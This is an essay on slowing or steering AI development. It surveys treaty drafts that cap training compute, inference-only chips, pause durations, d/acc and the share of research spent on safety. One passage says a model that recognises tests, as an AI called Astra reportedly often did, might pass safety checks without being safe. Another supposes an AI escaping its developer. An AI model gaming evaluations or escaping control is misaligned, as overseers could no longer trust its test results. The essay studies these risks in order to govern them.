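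A domestic slowdown could make the world less safe if it came at the wrong time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower keeps racing, a waiting period or a monthly limit on risk reduces the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the chance that somebody does. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the race, which lets the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. Rules that reserve compute for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and Gan treats its figures as a scenario rather than an estimate. But it gives a reason to prefer such compute caps if China won't slow down.

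AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* also summarises several levels of international agreement that Amodei described. Governments could most easily ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing all models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Lifland would start with the harder measures. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a long slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

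### A ceiling on training

The most detailed of the drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four researchers at MIRI. It would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The United States and China would govern it through an executive council and press other countries to join. It would work like this:

1. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones need neither.
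2. Governments find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They also track every new chip from the factory.
3. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Inspectors with physical access to the chips check that companies are running existing models rather than training new ones.
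5. Countries ban research that advances general AI or makes the agreement harder to verify. Work on narrow systems, such as self-driving cars, can continue.
6. If a country breaks the rules, the others begin with diplomacy and sanctions and can go on to disrupt its AI projects. In a talk called *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, one of the four, included the destruction of infrastructure among the possible measures.

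The draft would cap the compute used to build a model at about a quarter of what was used for DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could build a new one near frontier scale with today's methods.

The chip limit fits the training limits fairly well. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody could therefore exceed the lower limit at home unnoticed, but could hardly exceed the upper one.

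Some other plans track only newly made chips, because these will soon far outnumber the old ones. The draft rejects this approach on the grounds that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Each superpower would also suspect the other of hiding some. The draft calls for the whole world to join because a deal between the United States and China alone might last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

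The draft acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead in AI under the agreement, that sensitive information could leak to inspectors, and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. Washington has moved no closer to signing since then, in the first year of Trump's "stay ahead" policy.

### Chips that can't train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus.

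Running a finished model doesn't involve adjusting the numbers inside it, so engineers can design chips that run models efficiently but are useless in practice for training new ones. Under the plan, factories would switch from chips that can train models to these inference-only chips. Engineers could also design the new chips to run only models that had passed safety standards. Governments would register the old chips, check that nobody was training on them, and phase them out as replacements arrived.

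An extreme version of such a chip already exists. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one that Taalas, a Toronto start-up, built with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B permanently etched into the silicon. Taalas says it produces about 17,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second for each user, compared with 1,900 on the previous fastest hardware. But Llama 3.1 8B is tiny by 2026 standards, so this doesn't prove the method works for frontier models.

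Few companies want a chip that can run only one model while better models appear every few months. In an article for Mint, Fithian, Holliday and a colleague point out that a pause would solve this problem. A pause might create another, because the owners of such chips couldn't simply install a corrected model if somebody found a dangerous flaw in the approved one. The Taalas chip allows small adjustments, which might be enough to fix some flaws but also to remove some safeguards.

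The plan depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing them, and it relies on a single German company, Zeiss, for mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and that only three firms make their high-speed memory. A handful of governments could therefore stop production.

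Existing chips are harder to control, as Barnett also argues, but Fithian thinks it would be hard to hide enough of them to matter. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, probably for four to six months. A company that buys $10 million of computer equipment normally declares it to save tax, which leaves a record. According to Fithian, all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

Most of these suppliers are in countries allied with the United States, and China is trying to do without them. It can already build the second-best type of chip-printing machine, though it still needs foreign parts. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities haven't let domestic AI companies buy the advanced American chips that Washington approved for sale. That sends more business to Chinese chipmakers, so the longer a chip agreement takes to negotiate, the more it will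 depend on Beijing's cooperation. Holliday and Fithian study only the case in which each government wants to pause if it can verify that the other is pausing.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes approaching superintelligence more slowly for safety, but it allows AI to become much stronger than today's before a pause. In its scenario, which it calls a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and start again in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime. A series of shocks persuades the US government that it has lost control, and it turns to China because Chinese companies would continue if the United States slowed down alone.

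| | MIRI draft | Hardwired pause | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Large training runs and frontier research | Production of training chips, and frontier training | Frontier development, from 2035 |
| Existing chips | Inspectors monitor them | Governments register and retire them | Inspectors count and audit them |
| Research | Ban on work towards superintelligence | Declared projects at shared sites | Both countries can see it |
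| Restart | When safety conditions are met | After about ten years | 2040 |

Plan A would give safety researchers expert-level AI. The MIRI draft rejects waiting for AI that capable, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who can train one. Plan A therefore accepts a harder control problem in exchange for better safety research tools.

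### How long could a pause hold?

Each country needs enough time to respond if the other secretly starts again. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries, and has less to copy as it gets closer.

But the number of chips in the model doubles every six months, even during the pause, so a country that cheats later has more compute. After two years of pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. Inspectors would have to find violations faster, which costs more, until the inspections cost one side more than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months.

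Halving the cost of inspections would extend this to 31.8 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries verifiably did matching amounts of safety research, the agreement could last 25.5 months. Plan A's pause has to last 60 months. The exact figures come from invented payoffs, so they don't show that Plan A would fail, but they show why compute growth matters during a pause as well as after it.

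A hardwired pause would address this problem directly, because the stock of chips that can train models would stop growing and then shrink. But better algorithms would still make each hidden chip more useful. Someone who broke the agreement would gain little from rebuilding GPT-6 Astra, which people could already use, so suppose they wanted a model that takes ten times as much effective compute as Astra. Training it now would take about a million chips running for four to six months. The table shows how many chips it would take later, at different rates of algorithmic progress.

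| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 580,000 chips | 400,000 chips | 160,000 chips |
| 1.5-fold | 300,000 chips | 130,000 chips | 17,000 chips |
| 3-fold | 37,000 chips | 4,100 chips | 17 chips |

Threefold is the low end of the range that Barnett cites for recent years. If that rate continued, by the end of a ten-year pause the job would take about as many chips as the MIRI draft lets people keep without inspection. Cheap chip factories would also become a danger. *How to Catch a GPU* describes secret factories for frontier chips as infeasible today because they are so large and complex, but predicts that this will change once simpler chips are good enough.

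A halt to large training runs would also slow the search for better algorithms, though nobody knows by how much. The Mint article says a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

With inference-only chips, AI itself would remain a large source of algorithmic progress. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, and it could keep looking for better algorithms on chips that can't train anything. The MIRI draft warned in 2025 that once AI could do much of this research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. A hardwired pause that began now would face that problem immediately. Refusing to approve the models that are best at AI research might help, but those are also the models that customers most want for programming.

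### Watching researchers

The MIRI draft would restrict research as well as chips, partly because progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, a gain that would ordinarily take nearly two years. Another such discovery could weaken an agreement with little warning.

The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so officials could interview many of them and offer whistleblowers protection. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing American and Chinese inspectors inside the frontier companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs and code, and see how the company used its chips, but they couldn't change anything. Such inspections could probably enforce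 quite detailed rules, such as a ban on letting AI do research autonomously, but they wouldn't find an undeclared laboratory.

It would also show each country the other's best ideas. Gan cites earlier work arguing that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also threaten a country's security. Gan's model counts only the money and effort that inspections take, so it is too optimistic on this point. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness has an advantage, since people could learn which developments are frightening and stop them. That is easier to accept for the country that is behind.

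### Who decides when to start again?

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Red-lighting is simpler because inspectors only have to establish that nobody is training a more powerful model, whereas green-lighting requires them to judge whether a proposed model is safe. They may need to see the model's algorithms to do that, in which case a joint institution would have to share valuable secrets among its members.

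It is tempting to halt first and work out the rest later. Carlsmith warns that if the halt can't last very long, these questions will become urgent almost at once. The three plans deal with them differently:

- The MIRI draft suggests conditions for resuming, including a field of alignment research with years of success behind it and broad agreement that its methods work. But the two superpowers would have to agree that the conditions had been met, and whichever expected to lose the next race would have a reason to say no.
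- Plan A has a date. A date is easy to verify, but safety research may not be finished by then.
- A hardwired pause would be slow to reverse, because factories would have to start making training chips again. This would prevent a sudden race at the end. It would also delay any benefits from a model that everybody agreed was safe.

Safety research has to continue during a slowdown, and some of it requires training models. The hardwired plan would allow "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training chips for declared work. Those sites would have some of the world's best equipment for restarting frontier development, so it would matter a great deal who ran them.

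### Who would hold the power?

Enforcing any of these agreements would give someone unusual power over AI. Carlsmith worries most about this, and about democracies unwisely giving up ground to authoritarian governments. Some opponents of a pause fear that a worldwide system for enforcing it could support a permanent tyranny. A government that tracks every large group of chips and interviews AI researchers could use the same powers against its critics.

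The MIRI draft concedes that governments could abuse its provisions but argues that the present course is worse. Without an agreement, a private company may build superintelligence, and one to ten people might then control the most powerful technology in history. Supervision by several countries and limits on what inspectors may look for could reduce the risk of abuse.

This comparison favours the draft less than it seems to. Those few people would gain such power only if they managed to align the superintelligence, and MIRI expects them to fail. In MIRI's view, then, the strongest argument for the agreement is that it prevents extinction. The argument about power should matter more to someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy, because they would consider extinction less likely and a takeover by a few people more likely.

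Companies could gain too much power as well. If chips ran only approved models, their owners would be protected from new competitors for a decade. The Mint article accepts that the models' developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them. Price controls or compulsory licensing might prevent this, but both would need a regulator strong enough to stand up to companies the whole economy relied on.

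### Rules made in a hurry

Carlsmith also warns that a badly designed slowdown could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. People would notice higher prices or lost jobs, but they couldn't see the catastrophe that a successful slowdown had prevented.

The opposite reaction could also do damage. Fist and colleagues fear that public anger over the disruption AI causes will lead to badly reasoned rules, such as broad bans on new data centres. Such a ban would harm hospitals that use AI as well as companies that train it, and could push construction into countries where inspectors have less access. The coalition of 2026 would also find this kind of measure the easiest to agree on.

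One way to avoid this is to prepare the better measures early. Fist and colleagues want the government to invest in technology for verifying agreements between countries that don't trust each other. The MIRI draft includes a version that begins with transparency and confidence-building and adds restrictions in stages. Neither the investment nor the first stage commits anyone to a slowdown, so people who doubt that one is necessary could support both.

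Holliday thinks that lack of political will may be the greatest obstacle to the hardwired pause, but that this could change within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure. Verification tools would take longer than that to develop. If the attacks came first, the government would have to rely on powers it already had, such as the export controls it used in its letter against Fable 5.

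## How can research be steered towards safer technology?

People who doubt that governments will slow AI can still try to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that protections are ready before the dangers. Sandberg traces this idea to the followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi, who worked out how to defend besieged cities and taught the methods to states under attack, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. The order can matter a great deal. Sandberg points out that people could in principle have invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas.

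### From Bostrom to risk-sensitive innovation

Bostrom named this idea "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He proposed it because he thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could still affect how fast each technology developed, and perhaps which came first. In biology, for example, vaccines, sensors and protective gear should come before new biological weapons.

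Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) published the peer-reviewed version of this approach in *Risk-sensitive innovation*. The approach is to start from a specific risk and look across all the related technologies for any that would raise or lower it. This may lead to delaying or halting a risky technology as well as funding a protective one, so the approach includes some slowing. It works only if somebody can anticipate what a technology will do and can also change how soon it arrives, and the paper concludes that both are sometimes possible. In earlier drafts, Sandbrink, Sandberg and three co-authors also wrote that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, and that it is one way to generate ideas, which then need wider scrutiny.

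### Three routes to a safer technology

A safety technology changes the risky system itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks. Alignment research is the equivalent for AI. The locks also show what can go wrong when safety measures are added late. According to Sandberg, officers resented them, and the codes may have been all zeros for years.

Defensive technologies protect people from a risky system without changing the system itself. For example, an AI tool that finds and repairs flaws in software makes that software harder for both people and AI systems to attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes such tools among its priorities, along with faster repair of flaws in critical infrastructure.

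A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests in *d/acc* building AI as tools rather than as highly autonomous agents. He wants AI that responds regularly to what its user intends, because it would be unlikely to do anything catastrophic unless the user wanted it to. For example, a programmer might approve each change that an AI proposes instead of leaving a group of agents to work overnight. This is slower, so a customer who wants the work done by morning will prefer the agents.

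### What would make a researcher switch?

Suppose a research team expects to earn $10 million from a capabilities project and $4 million from a safety project. Anyone who wants the team to choose safety has to close a gap of $6 million. There are several ways to do it:

- A grant pays the $6 million in advance, whatever the result. This suits early research, when nobody can describe the result they want, but the funder loses the money if the project fails.
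- A prize pays only for success. A team with a one-in-five chance of winning would need a prize of $30 million, and a judge has to be able to recognise success. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing, according to Schneier, in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*.
- A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, if it meets a specification. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Such a promise makes it worthwhile to build factories as well as do research.
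- A tax or legal liability makes the capabilities project less attractive instead. A 1% chance of having to pay $600 million in damages takes $6 million off its expected value, if the company has $600 million to lose.
- Publication rules change what researchers can gain in reputation and what others can build on. The United States has long kept some patents secret for national security. Sandberg reports that this reduced further invention and commercial use, even after the government lifted the secrecy.
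- Access to compute changes what a team is able to do. Academics who can't run experiments on a large model won't study one, however much a funder pays them, so a government could reserve chips for defensive work.

Buterin also proposes holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks into it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give everyone with a computer network or a biology laboratory a reason to secure it.

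Funding may also change how researchers describe their work more than what they do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that when he publishes an essay recommending something to Ethereum developers, perhaps 10% of their behaviour changes, and the other 90% is what they were already doing, described differently. If safety funding worked the same way, $100 million would pay for about $10 million of new safety research.

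### Prices, patents and clean energy

Economists who study directed technical change look at how prices and policies affect what people invent. In 1932 John Hicks suggested that when something becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu later added that inventors also prefer large markets, which can draw them towards whatever is already cheap and common. Inventors build on what they know, so a technology that is ahead tends to attract more research.

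In a 2012 model, Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and two colleagues showed how a government could break that pattern. It taxes dirty production and subsidises clean research until the clean technology catches up, after which companies continue without help. The policy can be temporary only if clean products are good replacements for dirty ones. Waiting makes the change slower and more expensive, because the dirty technology pulls further ahead. If AI works the same way, money for safer designs helps most early on, and helps little if customers would never accept the design.

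Several studies measure how strongly energy research responds to prices. David Popp (2002) compared American patents with energy prices from 1970 to 1994 and found a long-run elasticity of about 0.35, so doubling the price of energy would raise the share of patents on saving or replacing it by about 27% (2^0.35 = 1.27). More than half of the effect came within five years. Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that when fuel prices were 10% higher, carmakers around the world filed about 10% more patents on clean technologies such as electric cars and about 6% fewer on combustion engines.

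A carbon price redirects less research when it applies to few companies. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre (2016) compared companies regulated under the European Union's carbon market with similar unregulated ones. They found that the market increased low-carbon patents by as much as 10% at the regulated companies, but by only about 1% in Europe as a whole.

Subsidies can also work, at least when they are small and early. Sabrina Howell (2017) compared companies that narrowly won grants from the US Department of Energy with those that narrowly missed them. A first grant of $150,000 increased a company's chance of later raising venture capital from 10% to 19%, and also increased its patents and revenue. Later grants of about $1 million had much less effect.

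Together these studies are good evidence that people can steer research. They also suggest that steering takes years, which is a problem if dangerous AI is two years away. Patents are also only ideas, and some of these ideas never cut emissions.

### Ten doublings of solar power

The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% every time the total number ever shipped has doubled. After ten doublings, the price is

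0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11% of the original. Ten doublings multiply total output by 1,024. The early ones are cheap, because going from one megawatt to two takes only one more megawatt, while going from 512 to 1,024 takes 512. A government that subsidises the first buyers can therefore bring the price down quickly, and a lower price attracts buyers who need no subsidy.

Solar panels became cheaper as more were sold, but this doesn't prove that sales caused the price to fall. Better research could have made panels cheaper, which would then have increased sales. Sandberg lists other possible causes, including standardisation and practice in the factory, and notes that technologies which never got cheaper may be missing from the data. Still, solar power is the best example of a deliberately developed substitute. Sandberg prefers it to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which probably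 brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more but used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

### Nobody sells safety by the kilowatt-hour

Solar power had two advantages that AI safety lacks. People already paid for electricity, so there was a market for better panels, and anyone could measure progress in dollars per watt.

Customers have little reason to pay for a safety method that prevents an AI catastrophe, because everyone benefits whether or not they paid. Customers also couldn't easily tell whether it worked. A government could promise $10 billion for a reliable alignment method, but it would need a test for reliability, and a model that recognises tests, as OpenAI's Astra often did, might pass without being safe. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automated research may speed up capabilities more than safety because safety is harder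 to measure.

Customers pay for some kinds of safety, such as a model that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files. Demand can also rise after a disaster. In Rotman Insights Hub's *The rise of risk-mitigating technologies*, the economist Alberto Galasso observed that covid had made people care much more about safety and advised companies to design products accordingly. But Buterin complained that support for basic measures such as air filtering had stalled by 2023 and 2024. Demand for safer AI might likewise rise after a frightening incident and then fall before the products are ready.

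Some defensive work is easier to fund by results than alignment research, because its results are easier to measure. A judge can count the flaws a tool finds in software, or time how long a filter takes to clear a room of viruses. Prizes and purchase commitments therefore suit such work better, while alignment research will probably depend on grants for some time.

### One willing funder

Steering has an advantage over restraint that doesn't depend on markets. Restraint fails if one company takes a dangerous step, even if all the others judge it too risky. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Sandberg points out that the same effect helps beneficial projects, because a project will still happen if one funder accepts it, even if most wrongly turn it down.

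Suppose ten funders each have a 25% chance of seeing the value of a good safety project, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one pays for it is 94% (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Now suppose ten developers each have a 90% chance of holding back from a dangerous experiment. The chance that all ten hold back is only 35% (0.9¹⁰).

Buterin's donation is an example of how private money can steer research without any government's agreement. In 2021 he received a large amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, and gave much of it to a covid relief group in India. He expected the group to get at most $25 million for it, but the group raised about $470 million. Part of the money went to Balvi, an effort to develop better masks, home tests, air filters and ways to detect outbreaks early.

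The argument applies better to inventing safer technology than to getting it adopted. One funder can pay to develop a new air filter that any building can install. But one funder can't make every AI company adopt a safer training method, and a company that refuses may be the one that causes a disaster. Alignment research therefore needs only one willing funder at first, but nearly every AI company must later use the results. Funders may also all miss a project for the same reason, which would make the 94% figure too high. And one mistaken funder is enough to finance a harmful technology that its inventors describe as defensive.

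Offering money is also politically easier than taking something away. Sandberg notes that researchers get excited about new funding and resist cuts. This advantage disappears when the supply of a resource is fixed, as it is for chips in the short run, because reserving compute for safety means taking it from other users.

### Sandberg's conditions

From these considerations Sandberg draws six conditions for success. The table gives a rough judgement of how well three projects meet them.

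| Condition | Indoor air filters | AI that finds software flaws | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can foresee its effects | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Several funders can judge it independently | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra effort can speed it up | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Research policy can influence it | Yes, but installation matters more | Yes | Partly |
| It acts directly on the danger and spreads easily | Yes | Yes, once users install the repairs | Only if developers adopt it |
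| It can itself be made safe | Yes | Partly | Partly |

Air filters fit Sandberg's conditions best and alignment fits them worst. He considers it a good sign when a technology is simple, unglamorous and little studied, and he thinks research helps most when it improves an existing technical core. Filters have such a core, whereas nobody agrees on what a complete solution to alignment would look like. But filters protect only against airborne disease, while a good alignment method would make AI itself less dangerous. A funder who followed the conditions strictly could therefore fund reliable projects that don't address the main risk.

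Regulators can also delay the use of what a successful project produces. In *Preparing for Launch*, Fist, Burga and Hwang expect American regulators to hold up new drugs for years, so a country that used AI to invent a drug against an engineered virus might be unable to use it in time.

### Which technologies are the safe ones?

Inventors have a poor record of predicting what their work will do. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar, and Soviet military censors let him publish because they saw no military use for the work. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop a stealth bomber.

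In another example, Bostrom's 2002 essay listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting, because it could help against other dangers such as tiny self-replicating machines. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective. People worried more about nanotechnology in 2002 and worry more about AI today, so Nielsen wonders how far the label simply reflects current fears.

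Even technologies that sound purely defensive can enable or encourage attacks. A shield against nuclear missiles might tempt its owner to strike first, and an army with a vaccine could release the disease it protects against. Protection can also shift risk onto other people. *Thinking Out Loud* gives the example of large cars, which endanger people in small ones. Nielsen concludes that independent people should keep reassessing which projects count as protective. This is more work than most funders do after making a grant.

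General-purpose technologies are the hardest to judge. Sandberg thinks foresight works best when the danger comes from a defining feature of a technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. A more capable general AI model helps attackers, defenders and everyone else, often in ways its developer didn't expect. Steering particular uses of AI is therefore easier than deciding whether a general model is protective.

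Whether a tool that both attackers and defenders can use helps defence can depend on timing. Suppose a developer gives a new flaw-finding model to the people who maintain important software 90 days before anyone else gets it. If they repair the flaws in 30 days and users install the repairs in another 30, those flaws are fixed before attackers get the model. If users take six months to install the repairs, attackers have about four months to use the model against unprotected systems.

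### Defensive acceleration

The best-known programme for steering technology towards defence is d/acc, which Buterin set out in his late 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. According to Fortune (2023), the essay was a reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. The name d/acc is short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin wants technology to advance quickly, with most effort going to inventions that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks freedom lasts longer where defence is easy, as in Switzerland, whose mountains helped to protect it.

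Buterin divides defence into four areas:

- Physical defence covers resilience as well as weapons, such as solar panels and local food production that keep working when supply chains fail.
- Biological defence includes testing sewage for new viruses, cleaning indoor air and making vaccines within days.
- Cyber defence includes encryption and software that programmers can mathematically prove to be free of certain errors.
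- Information defence covers scams and false claims. One example is Community Notes on the social network X, which displays corrections that people with opposing political views both rate as helpful.

Buterin imagines an engineered plague in which each patient infects 18 others, and thinks air filters or ultraviolet light in ordinary rooms might cut that to nine or fewer. The outbreak shrinks only when each patient infects fewer than one person, so cleaner air would help a lot but would not be enough alone. Starting from nine, masks, tests and vaccines would have to prevent about 89% of the remaining infections. He guesses that governments could get many such measures ready for at most $5 billion.

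### Does defence have to work everywhere?

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that steering research towards safer technology can keep the world safe. They argue that if powerful AI spreads to many people, some will be terrorists who don't fear retaliation, so defenders would have to block every kind of catastrophic attack. They call this "a very strong requirement" and expect some weapons, especially biological ones, to be much easier to build than to stop. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises a related concern that dealing with threats one at a time can give a false impression of protection while AI changes the whole environment in which people create weapons.

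Suppose there are five kinds of attack, and defences have a 95% chance of holding against each of the first four and a 50% chance against the fifth, biological attacks. The chance that they hold against all five is 41%. Raising the four strong defences to 99% increases it only to 48%, but raising biological defence to 80% increases it to 65%. This supports Barnett and Scher's point that the weakest area matters most, and funders can use the calculation to decide where to spend. An improvement from 41% to 65% would be very valuable, though still far short of safety.

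The strongest reply is that defenders improve too. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) answers a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and might wipe out humanity by 2030. He objects that such stories give the attacking AI enormous new powers while everybody else's abilities stay about the same. An AI that can design a plague should also be able to help people detect one and make vaccines. Some defences also work against attacks nobody has thought of; for example, a filter removes unknown viruses as well as familiar ones.

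The reply is most convincing for software. If everyone had a perfect flaw-finding tool, programmers would run it before releasing anything, and attackers with the same tool would find no flaws left. Human bodies are harder to repair. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that nobody can rewrite everyone's immune system the way a programmer rewrites faulty code. The reply also depends on defenders having AI nearly as good as the attacker's. If the attacker is an AI that has escaped from the leading company, defenders may have nothing comparable.

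Barnett and Scher accept that defensive technology could prevent some disasters, and that controlling the supply of dangerous materials would make a defensive strategy more workable. For example, companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers' orders. Screening would add a restriction to the strategy, but on the sale of DNA rather than the development of AI.

Buterin also proposes measures beyond defence. The criticism he found most compelling was that d/acc might suit a world with fifty years to prepare but not one with five. If time is short, he would start with liability and, if that weren't enough, create the means to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. Each approval would cover every chip at once, so nobody could exempt their own.

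## How much AI research goes to safety, and who pays for it?

AI researchers have changed direction faster than the inventors in the energy studies, who took several years to respond to prices. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. This is the best evidence that people can steer AI research without slowing it. But it covers only published papers, and most frontier work happens inside companies, where safety's share of staff and compute seems to be lower.

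### From nine papers to a thousand

The conference figures cover all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covers misalignment and the risks of frontier models, including work on interpretability, training models to behave well, and finding ways around their safeguards. It excludes fairness and general reliability. By this definition, the conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, not yet including NeurIPS 2026.

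Classification errors can't easily explain the rise. Only 0.3% of papers counted as safety in 2019, so the classifier can't have mislabelled much more than 0.3% of that year's ordinary papers as safety. For errors alone to produce the 8.3% figure, that error rate would have to be more than 25 times higher for recent abstracts. It may have risen somewhat, because authors now mention safety more often and the classifier relies only on how they describe their work. The boundary is also fuzzy, since interpretability counts as safety but the closely related field of explainable AI doesn't. The count also leaves out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

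An older estimate, *The state of global AI safety research* from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, put safety at 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022. It counted about 30,000 safety articles among roughly 1.5 million AI articles with an English title or abstract. The two estimates can't be read as a trend, because the older one covered far more than three selective conferences and defined safety more broadly, including algorithmic fairness and gender bias. It also found that the number of safety articles published each year had roughly quadrupled by 2022, so the growth began before ChatGPT.

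The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than the number of papers about it. By one count, about 400 people worked on safety full-time in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. Conference papers on safety nearly doubled every year from 2019 to 2026, while the number of technical staff doubled in three years. The count includes only people at known safety organisations, so it misses many Chinese institutes and academics who study safety without using the label. Those academics probably wrote many of the new papers.

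### Inside the companies

Published papers are a poor guide to what frontier companies do. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke used an AI model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share classified as safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, contrary to the companies' reputations. Commenters pointed out that the analysis missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog and that companies rarely publish research that would improve their best models.

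Selective publication can greatly distort estimates of safety's share of AI research. If a company runs 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and publishes eight of the safety projects and nine of the capabilities projects, safety is 10% of its research but 47% of its publications.

Staff numbers measure safety effort more directly. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column from March 2026, reports a count by the business intelligence firm Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn and other public sources. It found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. xAI didn't reply, and the other three companies said the estimate was too low but didn't give a better one. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams. Glass.ai found 119 safety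 staff at Anthropic, while the 2025 count of the whole field included only 40 technical safety staff there, so these numbers are very uncertain. Even if the true total were three times as high, safety staff would make up only about a tenth of the workforce.

Anthropic has published the most useful figure on compute. In one week of July 2026, 6% of its research compute went to safety, and the share was 12% for research carried out by AI, according to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it had counted work as capabilities work when it helped safety and capabilities equally. The figures still cover only one week at one company. OpenAI's figure of about 20% for monitoring isn't comparable because it isn't a share of research.

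Chinese companies disclose less. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and nine of those had results by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately, and the review gave no comparable figure for American companies.

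These figures change the comparison between a $9 million donation to safety research and a $9 million campaign for an industry-wide compute cap. That comparison assumed the safety field spends $100 million a year. If each of the 1,100 people counted in 2025 costs $250,000 a year, the field spends about $275 million. If a frontier company spends $10 billion a year on research compute, 6% of that adds another $600 million. The $250,000 and $10 billion figures are guesses. The last column gives the chance of success the campaign would need to match the donation, for someone who is 60% sure that slowing AI helps.

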